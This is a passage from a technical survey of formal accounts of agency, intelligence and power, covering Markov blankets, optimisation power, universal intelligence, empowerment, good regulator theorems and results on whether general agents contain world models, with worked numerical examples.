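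Another dispute is about how common blankets are. Raja and colleagues argued that some interesting systems have none, so the principle cannot apply to them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies with a result about "soft" blankets, which may leak. A blanket index measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, and as systems gain more dimensions, the probability of finding a blanket between their parts approaches 1. This helps the principle cover everything, but makes it less useful for identifying agents, because nearly every large system would have a blanket.

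*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) reserves human-like agency for blanketed systems that model what would happen if they acted in different ways. Such a system can intend a future that never comes about. On this account, people have goals and the weather does not, although both may minimise free energy from moment to moment. Finding a system's boundary is therefore only a first step, because whether the system is an agent in this sense depends on the model inside the boundary.

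### Knowledge that keeps a system going

In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a test that doesn't require the system to hold beliefs. They call information semantic if the system needs it to stay in existence. To measure it, we scramble the correlations between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much worse the system becomes at maintaining itself.

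Suppose the mouse will starve tonight unless it finds the cheese. It survives with probability 0.8 by following the smell. If we scramble this information, so that the smell still comes from each side equally often but no longer depends on where the cheese is, the mouse survives with probability 0.5. The information therefore raised its chance of survival by 0.3. The smell carried 0.19 nats of information about the cheese, and the mouse needed all of it to keep its 0.8 chance. The mouse may also know whether a lamp is on in the next room, but scrambling that knowledge doesn't change its chance of survival, so none of it is semantic.

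Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by entropy rather than by counting survivors. A living mouse stays within a narrow range of temperatures and chemical states, whereas a dead one can decay into a vast number of different states. High viability therefore means a low-entropy distribution over the system's later states. Their definition correctly excludes a rock, which stays in one piece without the help of information about its surroundings. It also excludes the chess program, because information about the board doesn't help keep the computer running unless its owner would switch it off for losing.

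The result for the thermostat depends heavily on where we draw the system's boundary. Information about the temperature does almost nothing to preserve the thermostat itself, but if the system is the whole house, the same information may keep the pipes from freezing and bursting. An investigator could try many boundaries and compare the results, but would still have to choose how far ahead to look and which starting conditions to consider.

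Once those choices are fixed, the dynamics determine the loss of viability. It is a further assumption that survival is what matters, and this fits people imperfectly. A parent who runs into a burning building to save a child uses accurate knowledge of the layout, but this knowledge has negative value when measured by the parent's own survival.

### Goals from self-maintenance

Biologists and philosophers who ground goals in self-maintenance ask both whether a system lasts and how it produces itself. Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions belong to this tradition. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that persistence alone is too weak a criterion. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all settle into stable patterns, but the standards for their success or failure have different sources. A hammer's user decides what it is for, whereas a part of a cell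 has a function because it helps maintain the organisation that allows the part to work.

López-Díaz and Gershenson use the word "constraints" for structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that direct physical processes. Constraints wear out, so a living system has to keep rebuilding them. They argue that this rebuilding has to happen over several timescales, and that a diagram without time therefore leaves out something essential. A reaction may finish in a moment, while the enzyme that speeds it up lasts much longer before the cell has to replace it.

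Their theory separates four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** the system rebuilds its own constraints while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it anticipates what may happen and adjusts its dealings with the environment accordingly.
- **Open-endedness:** it can remake its own sensors, means of action and standards of success.

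The underlying model represents a cell as a network of processes that make components and processes that assemble them. Deleting connections from the network produces weaker kinds of organisation. Some of these contain others, but some can't be ranked against each other, so the theory gives a partial order rather than a single ranking from rocks to people. Thermodynamics explains why the parts decay, but the biologist decides which parts count as constraints and at what scale to look. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that the same structure can play different roles at different scales, and they want experiments to show whether a real system has the organisation the model describes.

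In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi focus more on what starts an action. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions. They object to accounts based on the intentional stance because predicting behaviour is different from finding its mechanism.

The fourth level seems to conflict with physics. The average temperature of a room cannot change unless the motion of some molecules changes, and beliefs seem to depend on neurons in the same way. Philosophers call this kind of dependence "supervenience". If a belief can change only when the neurons do, it is hard to see how it could change first and then affect them.

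Ohmura and colleagues answer this question with a system that follows two sets of laws. The system has several large-scale quantities, each determined by the lower level, and a sequence of indices that determines how to combine them into a target. A feedback controller then moves the lower level towards that target. For example, when an arm reaches for a cup, the arm's position determines whether the hand is to the left of the cup and whether it is touching the cup, but not which of these relations is the target. The sequence can therefore change first, and the arm can follow without violating any physical law.

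This describes goal-switching clearly, but neurons in the brain have to store the sequence. If the lower level includes those neurons, a complete physical description of that level also fixes the sequence. The sequence is independent of the lower level only if that level leaves those neurons out, and a modeller has to decide what the level includes.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a test that every agent must pass, rather than a definition of agency. The test classifies systems by how their output R depends on their input I, with noise ε. A Class I system only scales its input, so R = αI + ε, where α doesn't depend on the input. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation T, so R = T[I] + ε, and may lose information or keep a memory. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes through the system's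 activity. The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents.

The thermostat is difficult to classify. The paper lists ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. By the paper's definition, both seem to belong in Class II, because knowing that the heating is on isn't enough to work out whether the room is at 12 degrees or 17.

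The line between Class II and Class III is harder to defend. Suppose a learning mouse has an internal state x and a rule with adjustable settings θ. We can say that the rule changes whenever θ does, which puts the mouse in Class III. But we can also treat x and θ together as one larger state that changes according to a fixed rule, which puts the same mouse, with the same behavior, in Class II. Physical measurements can show how x and θ change, but not which of them is state and which is rule. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* needed a similar decision about which variables were mechanisms.

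Physics can also rule out agency in some systems. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* requires an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably perform the best one. Building the model means copying information from the environment, and comparing actions means copying the model once for each action. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Given unlimited copies, the system could simulate every action, but the linearity of quantum mechanics would still prevent it from reliably picking the best. The paper concludes that an agent needs parts that behave classically, in which information can be copied freely. This result excludes purely quantum agents only if agency requires this kind of deliberation, because a system that follows a fixed rule, such as a thermostat, has no model to copy.

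## What would make an agent powerful?

Even a perfect test for agency would put a mouse and a chess champion in the same class. To say that the champion is more powerful, we have to decide what "powerful" means. It could mean being good at reaching one particular goal, being good at reaching many goals in many environments, or having a lot of control over what happens next. Something can be powerful in one of these senses but not in another. A chess computer is very good at chess but not at other things. A clever person in a locked cell could pursue many goals but has little control over what happens. A toddler alone in a power station's control room has a lot of control but is good at reaching few goals.

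### Skill at one goal

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of skill at a known goal in *Measuring Optimization Power*. We rank all possible outcomes by what the system wants, then ask what share of them is at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes).

Suppose a mouse runs through a maze with 12 forks in a row, so that it can end up in any of 2^12 = 4,096 chambers. Four of them contain cheese. If the mouse reaches one of these, 4 of the 4,096 outcomes, or 1 in 1,024, are at least as good as its own, so its optimisation power is 10 bits. Each time that share halves, optimisation power rises by one bit.

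A mouse that turns at random also reaches the cheese about once in every 1,024 runs, and on that run it gets the same 10 bits. Averaging over many runs removes most of the effect of luck. The random mouse averages about 0.01 bits per run, while a mouse that always finds the cheese averages 10.

The 10-bit figure assumes that all chambers count equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system doesn't act. Suppose the four cheese chambers all lie beyond the same ten turns, and the floor slopes so that a rolling marble takes each turn correctly three times in four. The marble reaches the cheese with probability 0.75^10, or about 0.056, so a mouse that gets there has only 4.2 bits. If we list just two outcomes, "cheese" and "no cheese", and weight them equally, the mouse has 1 bit. The number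 of bits changes even though the mouse behaves the same way in all three cases.

Yudkowsky takes the number to measure how surprised we would be by the outcome if nothing were optimising for it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replied that choosing the default distribution is the whole problem. It is harder to get a taco in a desert than in Berkeley, but to build that into the default we must already know which tasks are hard. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though neither is harder to press. Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate quantity. That is a fair answer, but it means a system can score highly just because it has a convenient button, even if it isn't skilful.

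### When the goal is unknown

We need to know the system's goal to do this calculation. If we can choose the goal afterwards, the triviality argument applies, and every system gets the maximum score.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed a measure that charges for the goal. It asks how rarely a random policy would do as well as the system's policy π at some utility function U, and then subtracts the complexity of U:

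g(π) = max over U of [−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π at U) − C(U)].

Here C is complexity in bits, and a random policy is drawn with probability proportional to 2^(−C), so simpler policies are more likely. In Kosoy's original version, the first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well. The two versions nearly agree when that policy has most of the probability. Kosoy also subtracts a penalty for attributing unusual beliefs to the system.

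Suppose that policies as good as a certain chess program are so rare that the first term is 5,000 bits, and that the goal of winning at chess takes 500 bits to specify. The program then scores at least 4,500. Shah's utility function, which rewards only the program's exact moves, also makes the first term about 5,000 bits. But specifying that utility function requires a copy of the policy, which takes about 5,000 bits too, so the score is about 0. The twitching robot can't score much above 0 with any goal, because its policy is so simple that random policies often match it.

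Kosoy at first rejected description length alone as a choice for C, because a short program can play chess perfectly by searching every possible game, given enough time. More generally, "find the best policy for this goal" is a short instruction, so the best policy is never much more complex than the goal and the beliefs behind it. She added penalties for time and memory. The time penalty depends on the logarithm of the time used, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. She later concluded that description length alone can work, because the beliefs that this version favours are uncomputable and no program can find the best policy for them.

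The penalty blocks Shah's trick, but somebody still has to choose how heavily it counts time and memory. A high score may also leave the goal uncertain. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent systems have well-defined goals and beliefs, but later wrote that her formal statement of this was probably false.

### Skill across environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter illustrate this with chess. If someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They represent the goal by a reward that the environment sends to the agent. The agent always tries to get reward, but each environment can reward something different.

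Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the measure in this form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν).

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. K(ν) is the description length of the environment, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward the policy π earns there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight in the sum.

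*Universal Intelligence* includes a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always guesses "one head" wins half the time, and one who always guesses "two heads" wins a quarter of the time. With coins that land heads 90 percent of the time, they win 18 percent and 81 percent of the time. Suppose these two games were the only environments. The last two columns of the table give each player's weighted average, first if the biased game takes one more bit to describe than the fair one, then if it takes three more.

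| Player | Fair coins | Biased coins | One bit longer | Three bits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Always guesses two heads | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Learns which coins are in use | about 0.50 | about 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The player who learns scores highest either way, which is the result the measure is meant to give. But the order of the other two reverses when the description lengths change, and those lengths depend on the reference machine.

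For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Switching machines changes description lengths by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Someone who uses these weights to predict a sequence will make a limited number of extra mistakes and then recover. Leike and Hutter show that universal intelligence has no such guarantee, because a single action can have permanent consequences.

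Leike and Hutter build a reference machine on which the policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. The machine gives a very large weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the system does nothing but gives zero reward forever if the system ever acts. They prove that the same construction works for every computable policy and can bring its score as close to the maximum as we like.

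A different reference machine can also make AIXI look unintelligent, even though AIXI has the highest possible score on its own. Suppose the other machine puts 99.9 percent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

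Such machines are hard to exclude as unnatural. If we required a machine to run ordinary programs with little extra code, some rigged machines would still pass. Leike and Hutter describe one that needs only 10 extra bits to do this, yet keeps AIXI on a chosen policy whenever that policy's expected average reward is above 0.001. We could exclude more rigged machines by also requiring that an ordinary machine can run their programs with little extra code. But then we would have to choose which machine counts as ordinary, which is the same problem we started with.

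Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose we call one policy better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is then better than any other. For any two policies that act differently at some point, some environment rewards the first one's choice at that point and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse.

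*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the reason for the weights, as a basis for the definition. Nobody can compute the score exactly, either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that it is computable only asymptotically, meaning that a program can get closer and closer to it, and say this makes it hard to build a practical test.

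Kosoy's measure is less sensitive to the reference machine because it compares complexities instead of adding up rewards. Changing the machine changes an agent's score by at most a constant, so no single machine can give an unlimited score to an agent that does nothing. But the constant can be large. On a machine with a strong chess program built in, the chess program in the earlier example would lose nearly all of its 4,500 bits.

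### Control over what happens next

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, since rich people also achieve things that would otherwise be unlikely. Some researchers directly measure how much control a system has over its future, whether or not it uses that control well.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced one such measure, empowerment, in 2005. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write it as

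empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O),

where A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation that follows it, and p(a) is a way of choosing the actions at random. I(A; O) is the mutual information, which is how many bits we learn about the observation from knowing the actions. The maximum is the capacity of the channel that runs from the system's actions to its later observations.

If a system can reliably put itself into any of four distinguishable states, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Noise reduces this. The mouse on ice chose left or right and reached the side it chose 75 percent of the time, so its empowerment is 0.19 bits. If it reached the chosen side 25 percent of the time, it would still have 0.19 bits, because it could steer by choosing the opposite side. At 50 percent, its empowerment would be zero.

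Empowerment treats all distinguishable states alike, even if nobody would care which of them came about. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues defined a quantity they called POWER, which brings goals back in. Instead of one goal, it uses a probability distribution over many:

POWER(state) = average, over goals, of the best value attainable from that state.

Their full definition also discounts later rewards and leaves out the reward for the starting state. Suppose a system can choose where to end up and stay there, and each goal gives every end state an independent random value between 0 and 1. The average best value is 0.5 with one reachable end state, 0.67 with two, and 0.8 with four. In general it is n/(n + 1) with n, so each additional option adds less. Turner and colleagues used POWER to argue that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals keeps options open.

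Empowerment and POWER can rank situations differently. For example, one room might have no exit but ten switches, each controlling a light, while another has two exits. The switches give a person 2^10 = 1,024 patterns to choose from, or 10 bits of empowerment, while the exits give 1 bit. But if the goals in the distribution concern only where the person ends up, the lights add nothing to POWER, which is 0.5 in the first room and 0.67 in the second. POWER therefore depends on the distribution of goals, much as universal intelligence depends on the weights.

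### Influence in both directions

Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with plasticity, which measures how much a system's observations influence its actions. Because the system and its environment keep affecting each other, they use a version of mutual information that counts only influence forward in time. They prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence on him is the same quantity as his responsiveness to her.

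They also prove that a system can't maximise both at once. Over n steps, their sum can't exceed n times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides the light, so the mouse can learn something new at every step. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and a mouse that stays there learns nothing about the coin. The limit applies over a given stretch of time, so the mouse could learn in one room and later take control in another.

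Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. But by their own result, the mouse's plasticity is its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If the mouse has both, then so does its environment, and we can't use the test to determine which of the two is the agent. An ordinary thermostat also passes the test whenever the room's temperature varies unpredictably and the heater affects it.

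Abel and colleagues point out another difficulty: every system has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its actions fully determine its observations. A chess program would have no plasticity against an opponent with one fixed reply to every position, even though the program responds to every move. They suggest measuring influence on a system's memory or beliefs instead, since the environment may look random to a system that can't remember everything.

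### Deep Blue, Kasparov and a child

If the goal is to win at chess, Deep Blue ranks above Kasparov, at least judging by its victory in their 1997 match, and a young child ranks last. Across a wide range of environments, Kasparov ranks first and Deep Blue probably last, since even a young child can learn new games. The second ranking uses Legg and Hutter's informal definition, because their formal score could favour any of the three, depending on the choice of reference machine.

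Empowerment gives yet another order. White has 20 legal opening moves, so both players have log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of control over the next position. The child has 10 bits of control over the lights, and Kasparov would have the same 10 bits in the child's seat. Abel and colleagues quote Philippe Capdepuy's earlier observation that empowerment is a potential quantity and does not depend on who is actually in control.

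### Limits on measuring optimisation

One might hope to improve on Yudkowsky's measure by using a utility function instead of a ranking, so that it matters how much better one outcome is than another. Such a measure would compare the default probabilities of the outcomes with their probabilities after the system acts. Six requirements seem reasonable:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce small changes in the score.
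2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
4. The score is zero if expected utility stays at its default level.
5. Higher expected utility gives a higher score.
6. The score for a gamble between two results is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

The sixth requirement makes the score an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes. The fifth requires those numbers to rank every lottery exactly as expected utility does, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they have the form a·u + b. The fourth determines b. The score is therefore the gain in expected utility over the default, multiplied by a factor that can depend on the default and the utility function but not on what the system does.

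This result doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's measure, which violates the first, fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose a mouse values getting nothing at 0, a cracker at 3 and cheese at 4, and all three are equally likely by default. A guaranteed cracker has an expected utility of 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good, so it scores log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. An even chance of cheese or nothing has an expected utility of only 2, which is below the default of 2.33, but it averages 0.79 bits because the cheese scores 1.58 bits half the time.

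Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth requirement instead. He would measure the smallest change to the default probabilities that the system needs to get a result at least as good as the one it achieved. One way to measure this change is the KL divergence, which compares one set of probabilities with another. If the default chance of cheese is 50 percent and the mouse raises it to 80 percent, the divergence from the default to the new probabilities is 0.32 bits. If the mouse makes cheese certain, the divergence is infinite. Reversing the comparison changes these figures to 0.28 bits and 1 bit. Without the sixth requirement, we can't score each run and average the scores, so we would have to know the mouse's chances of success before we could score it.

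## Must a capable agent contain a model of the world and goals?

A system can behave like an agent without being built like one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* separates the agent function, which is the system's policy, from the agent program that carries it out. Most of the definitions so far concern the function. A developer who hopes to find the goal inside an AI system, and perhaps change that goal, also needs to know about the program.

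One hard case is a machine that plays chess by looking up the best move in a table covering every legal position, of which there are more than 10^44. It would play perfectly, and we could predict it well by assuming that it wants to win, but it would never compare outcomes or think ahead.

Some capable systems were never given a procedure for planning. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to choose chess moves without searching through possible continuations, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games. The network is far too small to be a lookup table. The same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network from another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, with its usual search switched off. In selected positions, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity 92 percent of the time. A network that runs no explicit search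 may therefore have learned to look ahead.

### Two results from control theory

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, a regulator chooses a response R to each state S of a system, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

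H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z).

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot or cold. In cold weather, heating brings a house to 20 degrees and cooling brings it to 5. In hot weather, heating brings it to 35 and cooling brings it to 20. A regulator that always responds correctly keeps the house at 20, so the entropy of the house's temperature is 0. If it responds wrongly one time in ten, the entropy is 0.57 bits.

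Conant and Ashby proved, roughly, that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so its response is a function of the state, R = f(S). They called this a model because the responses correspond to the states. But Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the function can be trivial. If a well-insulated house stays at 20 degrees with everything switched off, the best regulator does nothing in any weather, yet it still counts as a model of the weather by the theorem's standard.

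John Wentworth proposed a fix in 2021. His regulator gets only partial information about the state and has to store what it needs in memory before it learns which of many games it must play. If the games are varied enough, the memory has to preserve the probability of each state given the evidence. For example, someone who might be offered any bet on tomorrow's weather needs to remember the odds, but could remember much less if they only had to decide whether to take an umbrella.

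In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), an observer chooses a "good set" of states and treats the system as an agent whose goal is to stay within that set. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the system, but these depend on the observer as much as on the system, so another observer might attribute different ones.

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is more specific about what a controller contains. If a controller must eliminate its error in the long run despite some class of disturbances, even if the system it controls changes slightly, then its feedback loop must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances.

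A heater illustrates this. Let e be how far a room is below its target temperature, d the rate at which the room loses heat, and u the heater's output, in units where

de/dt = d − u.

If d = 2 and the controller sets u = 4e, the room settles half a degree too cold, because the heater produces the required output of 2 only when e = 0.5. If the controller also has a memory x that accumulates past errors, so that dx/dt = e, and sets u = 4e + x, the error falls to 0 and x settles at 2. x then stays constant, as the heat loss does. If the heat loss rose and fell on a daily cycle, the controller would need an oscillator with a 24-hour period. In both cases the controller has to copy only the pattern of the heat loss, so it needs no model of the walls or windows.

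### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt consider a more demanding kind of success. Their agent has to adapt to changes in its environment without retraining, once somebody has told it what changed. They measure its performance by regret:

δ = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy.

Suppose a mouse that can't smell knows the probability q that the cheese is on the right, but we don't. An experimenter announces that, with probability m, they will move the cheese to the left arm wherever it started. The cheese will then be on the right with probability (1 − m)q, so the mouse should stop going right once this falls below 0.5. If it switches at m = 0.375, we can infer that (1 − 0.375)q = 0.5, so q = 0.8.

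The mouse's choices can also reveal which of two events causes the other. Suppose a lamp is usually on when the cheese is on the right. An assistant may put the cheese there because the lamp is on, or may switch the lamp on after putting the cheese there. Now suppose the experimenter switches the lamp on by hand before the assistant places the cheese, and announces this. The announcement changes the odds that the cheese is on the right only in the first case. A mouse that always responds correctly must therefore know more than the correlation between lamp and cheese.

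Richens and Everitt extend this procedure to whole causal diagrams. They prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all such changes and random mixtures of them, its policy determines the causal diagram and probabilities for every variable that affects its utility. If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. For example, a mouse with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch when the chance of cheese on the right was anywhere between 47.5 and 52.5 percent. If it switched at m = 0.375, we could conclude only that q was between 0.76 and 0.84. The recovered diagram might also omit weak causal links.

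They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. In simulations, they recovered models from policies in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how the models' errors depended on the policies' regret.

The result has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with changes to all the environment's variables, including ones it cannot observe.
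- The best policy must depend on the environment.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that its utility depends on. A doctor who sorts patients by risk meets this condition if the sorting doesn't change their health.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affect the best choice.

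*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) extends the result to sequences of decisions in which actions do affect the environment.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s never changes. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with bounded error.

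The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an instruction. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best policy succeeds).

Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. If δ = 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best policy does.

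To see how the extraction works, replace the mouse on ice with a robot that takes instructions. When it tries to go right from the middle square, it arrives 75 percent of the time. We can recover this number without watching it move:

1. Offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button, then try to go right 20 times and arrive at most k times. Or it can press a red button, make the same 20 attempts, and arrive more than k times.
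2. Record which button it presses first.
3. Raise k from 1 to 20 until the robot first presses green.
4. Estimate the probability as (k − 0.5) / 20.

The chance of arriving at most 14 times is 38 percent, and the chance of at most 15 is 59 percent. An ideal robot therefore first presses green at k = 15, which gives an estimate of 0.725. A robot with δ = 0.5 could first press green at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate would lie between 0.675 and 0.775. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

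Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate p̂ of a true probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Twenty attempts make a goal of depth 41, because each attempt consists of two subgoals and the button adds one more. For p = 0.75, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.306 |
| 401 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.097 |
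| 4,001 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.031 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent would at depth 4,001 gives as good a guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 401. But the error can still be large relative to a very small probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work on the next step, but not how likely it is to work. It would choose left over right whether their chances of working were 2 and 1 percent or 99 and 98 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy of this kind can't be used to put limits on any individual transition probability.

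They tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. For agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at a maximum goal depth of 10 to 0.031 at a depth of 600. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because asking more precise questions does not correct an agent's mistaken beliefs. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked well on average.

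These agents all planned with explicit world models. The procedure used only their policies, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model that is already there. The experiment doesn't show that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one in practice, so for those agents the conclusion depends on the theorem.

### What "contain" means

The theorem also applies to a lookup table with an entry for every history and every instruction. We could extract an accurate world model from such a table by querying it about the buttons, even though it only retrieves entries. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a policy that captures the world only implicitly,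 and the theorem establishes a world model in the latter sense.

The theorem does not cover the perfect chess table because the table has only one goal. If we asked it to lose, or to get a knight to a particular corner, it would still play to win. Skill at a single task, however great, is therefore not enough for the extraction procedure to work.

A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), relaxes some of the assumptions. It allows the agent to act at random, as long as δ is below 0.5. The limit matters because an agent that tosses a coin between the green and red buttons succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, but we learn nothing from its choice. For deterministic agents, the paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between only two sequences, and that the error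 can then shrink faster as depth increases.

Oddly, his extension of the theorem to partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent may achieve one without knowing it, and can do so by moving at random after its first choice. It only needs to know which of the two results is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the conclusion fails if the goals refer only to observations, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less.

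Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, rather than on every goal. He treats each test as a bet between two incompatible results. If the more likely result has probability 0.5 + m, and the agent bets on the less likely one with probability w, then

relative regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose the relative regret is 0.05. The agent then makes the wrong bet 5.6 percent of the time when the odds are 90 to 10, and 27.5 percent of the time when they are 55 to 45. Low regret therefore shows that the agent distinguishes clearly different odds, but is only weak evidence that it distinguishes close ones.

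Nayebi proves limits on how often an agent with low average regret can confuse histories that call for different bets in partly hidden environments. The agent's memory must therefore keep the distinctions that its tasks test, but it needn't keep any others. The recovered model doesn't generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently, even if it gives the right probabilities for each action separately.

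### Where are the goals?

Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case by recovering a world model from an agent's policy and goals, which assumes that we already know the goals.

If we are wrong about an agent's goal, we can also be wrong about what it knows. Suppose the robot on the ice knows that it arrives 75 percent of the time but wants to fail at every instruction. It would press the green button at k = 1, because arriving at most once in 20 attempts is almost impossible. The procedure would then estimate that going right works only 2.5 percent of the time.

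The theorem also does not require the agent to store a goal of its own. The agent receives the goal as an instruction, and if the agent is a lookup table, the goal just helps to select an entry. Similarly, a route planner can find a route to any destination but has no destination until somebody enters one.

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a programme of proving selection theorems, which concern the kinds of internal structure that evolution, training or economic competition would favour across a broad range of environments. A complete theorem would describe how the resulting agents represent both the world and their goals, and how these representations fit together. The coherence arguments are an early example, though they concern preferences rather than internal structure. Nayebi also presents his results as selection theorems, but they concern prediction and memory.

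In 2019 Scott Garrabrant raised the agent structure problem, the problem of determining when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like machinery. The lookup table shows that it does not always do so, but some process had to work out the table's entries. One could therefore look for the agent-like structure in that process, much as a thermostat's apparent goal comes from its designers.

In 2024 Alex Altair proposed formalising the problem by limiting the program's length. A lookup table for a wide range of environments would be enormous, so a short program that does well in all of them must exploit some regularity. Altair conjectured that such a program must be structured approximately like an agent, but offered this as a research direction, without a proof. Limiting length may not be enough to guarantee that structure. A thermostat's rule is short because its task is easy, and a short program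 that searches exhaustively, like the chess player in Kosoy's argument, need not store anything we would recognise as a belief. A theorem would also need a sufficiently varied set of tasks and a precise definition of agent structure.

### Looking for goals inside networks

Without such a theorem, researchers can look for goals in particular systems. In an early attempt, Xu and Rivera (2024) proposed that a policy is goal-directed if it appears nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few outcomes. They tested this in small decision problems. Their measure depends only on the policy, so it cannot distinguish a system that stores a goal from one that follows a table of actions.

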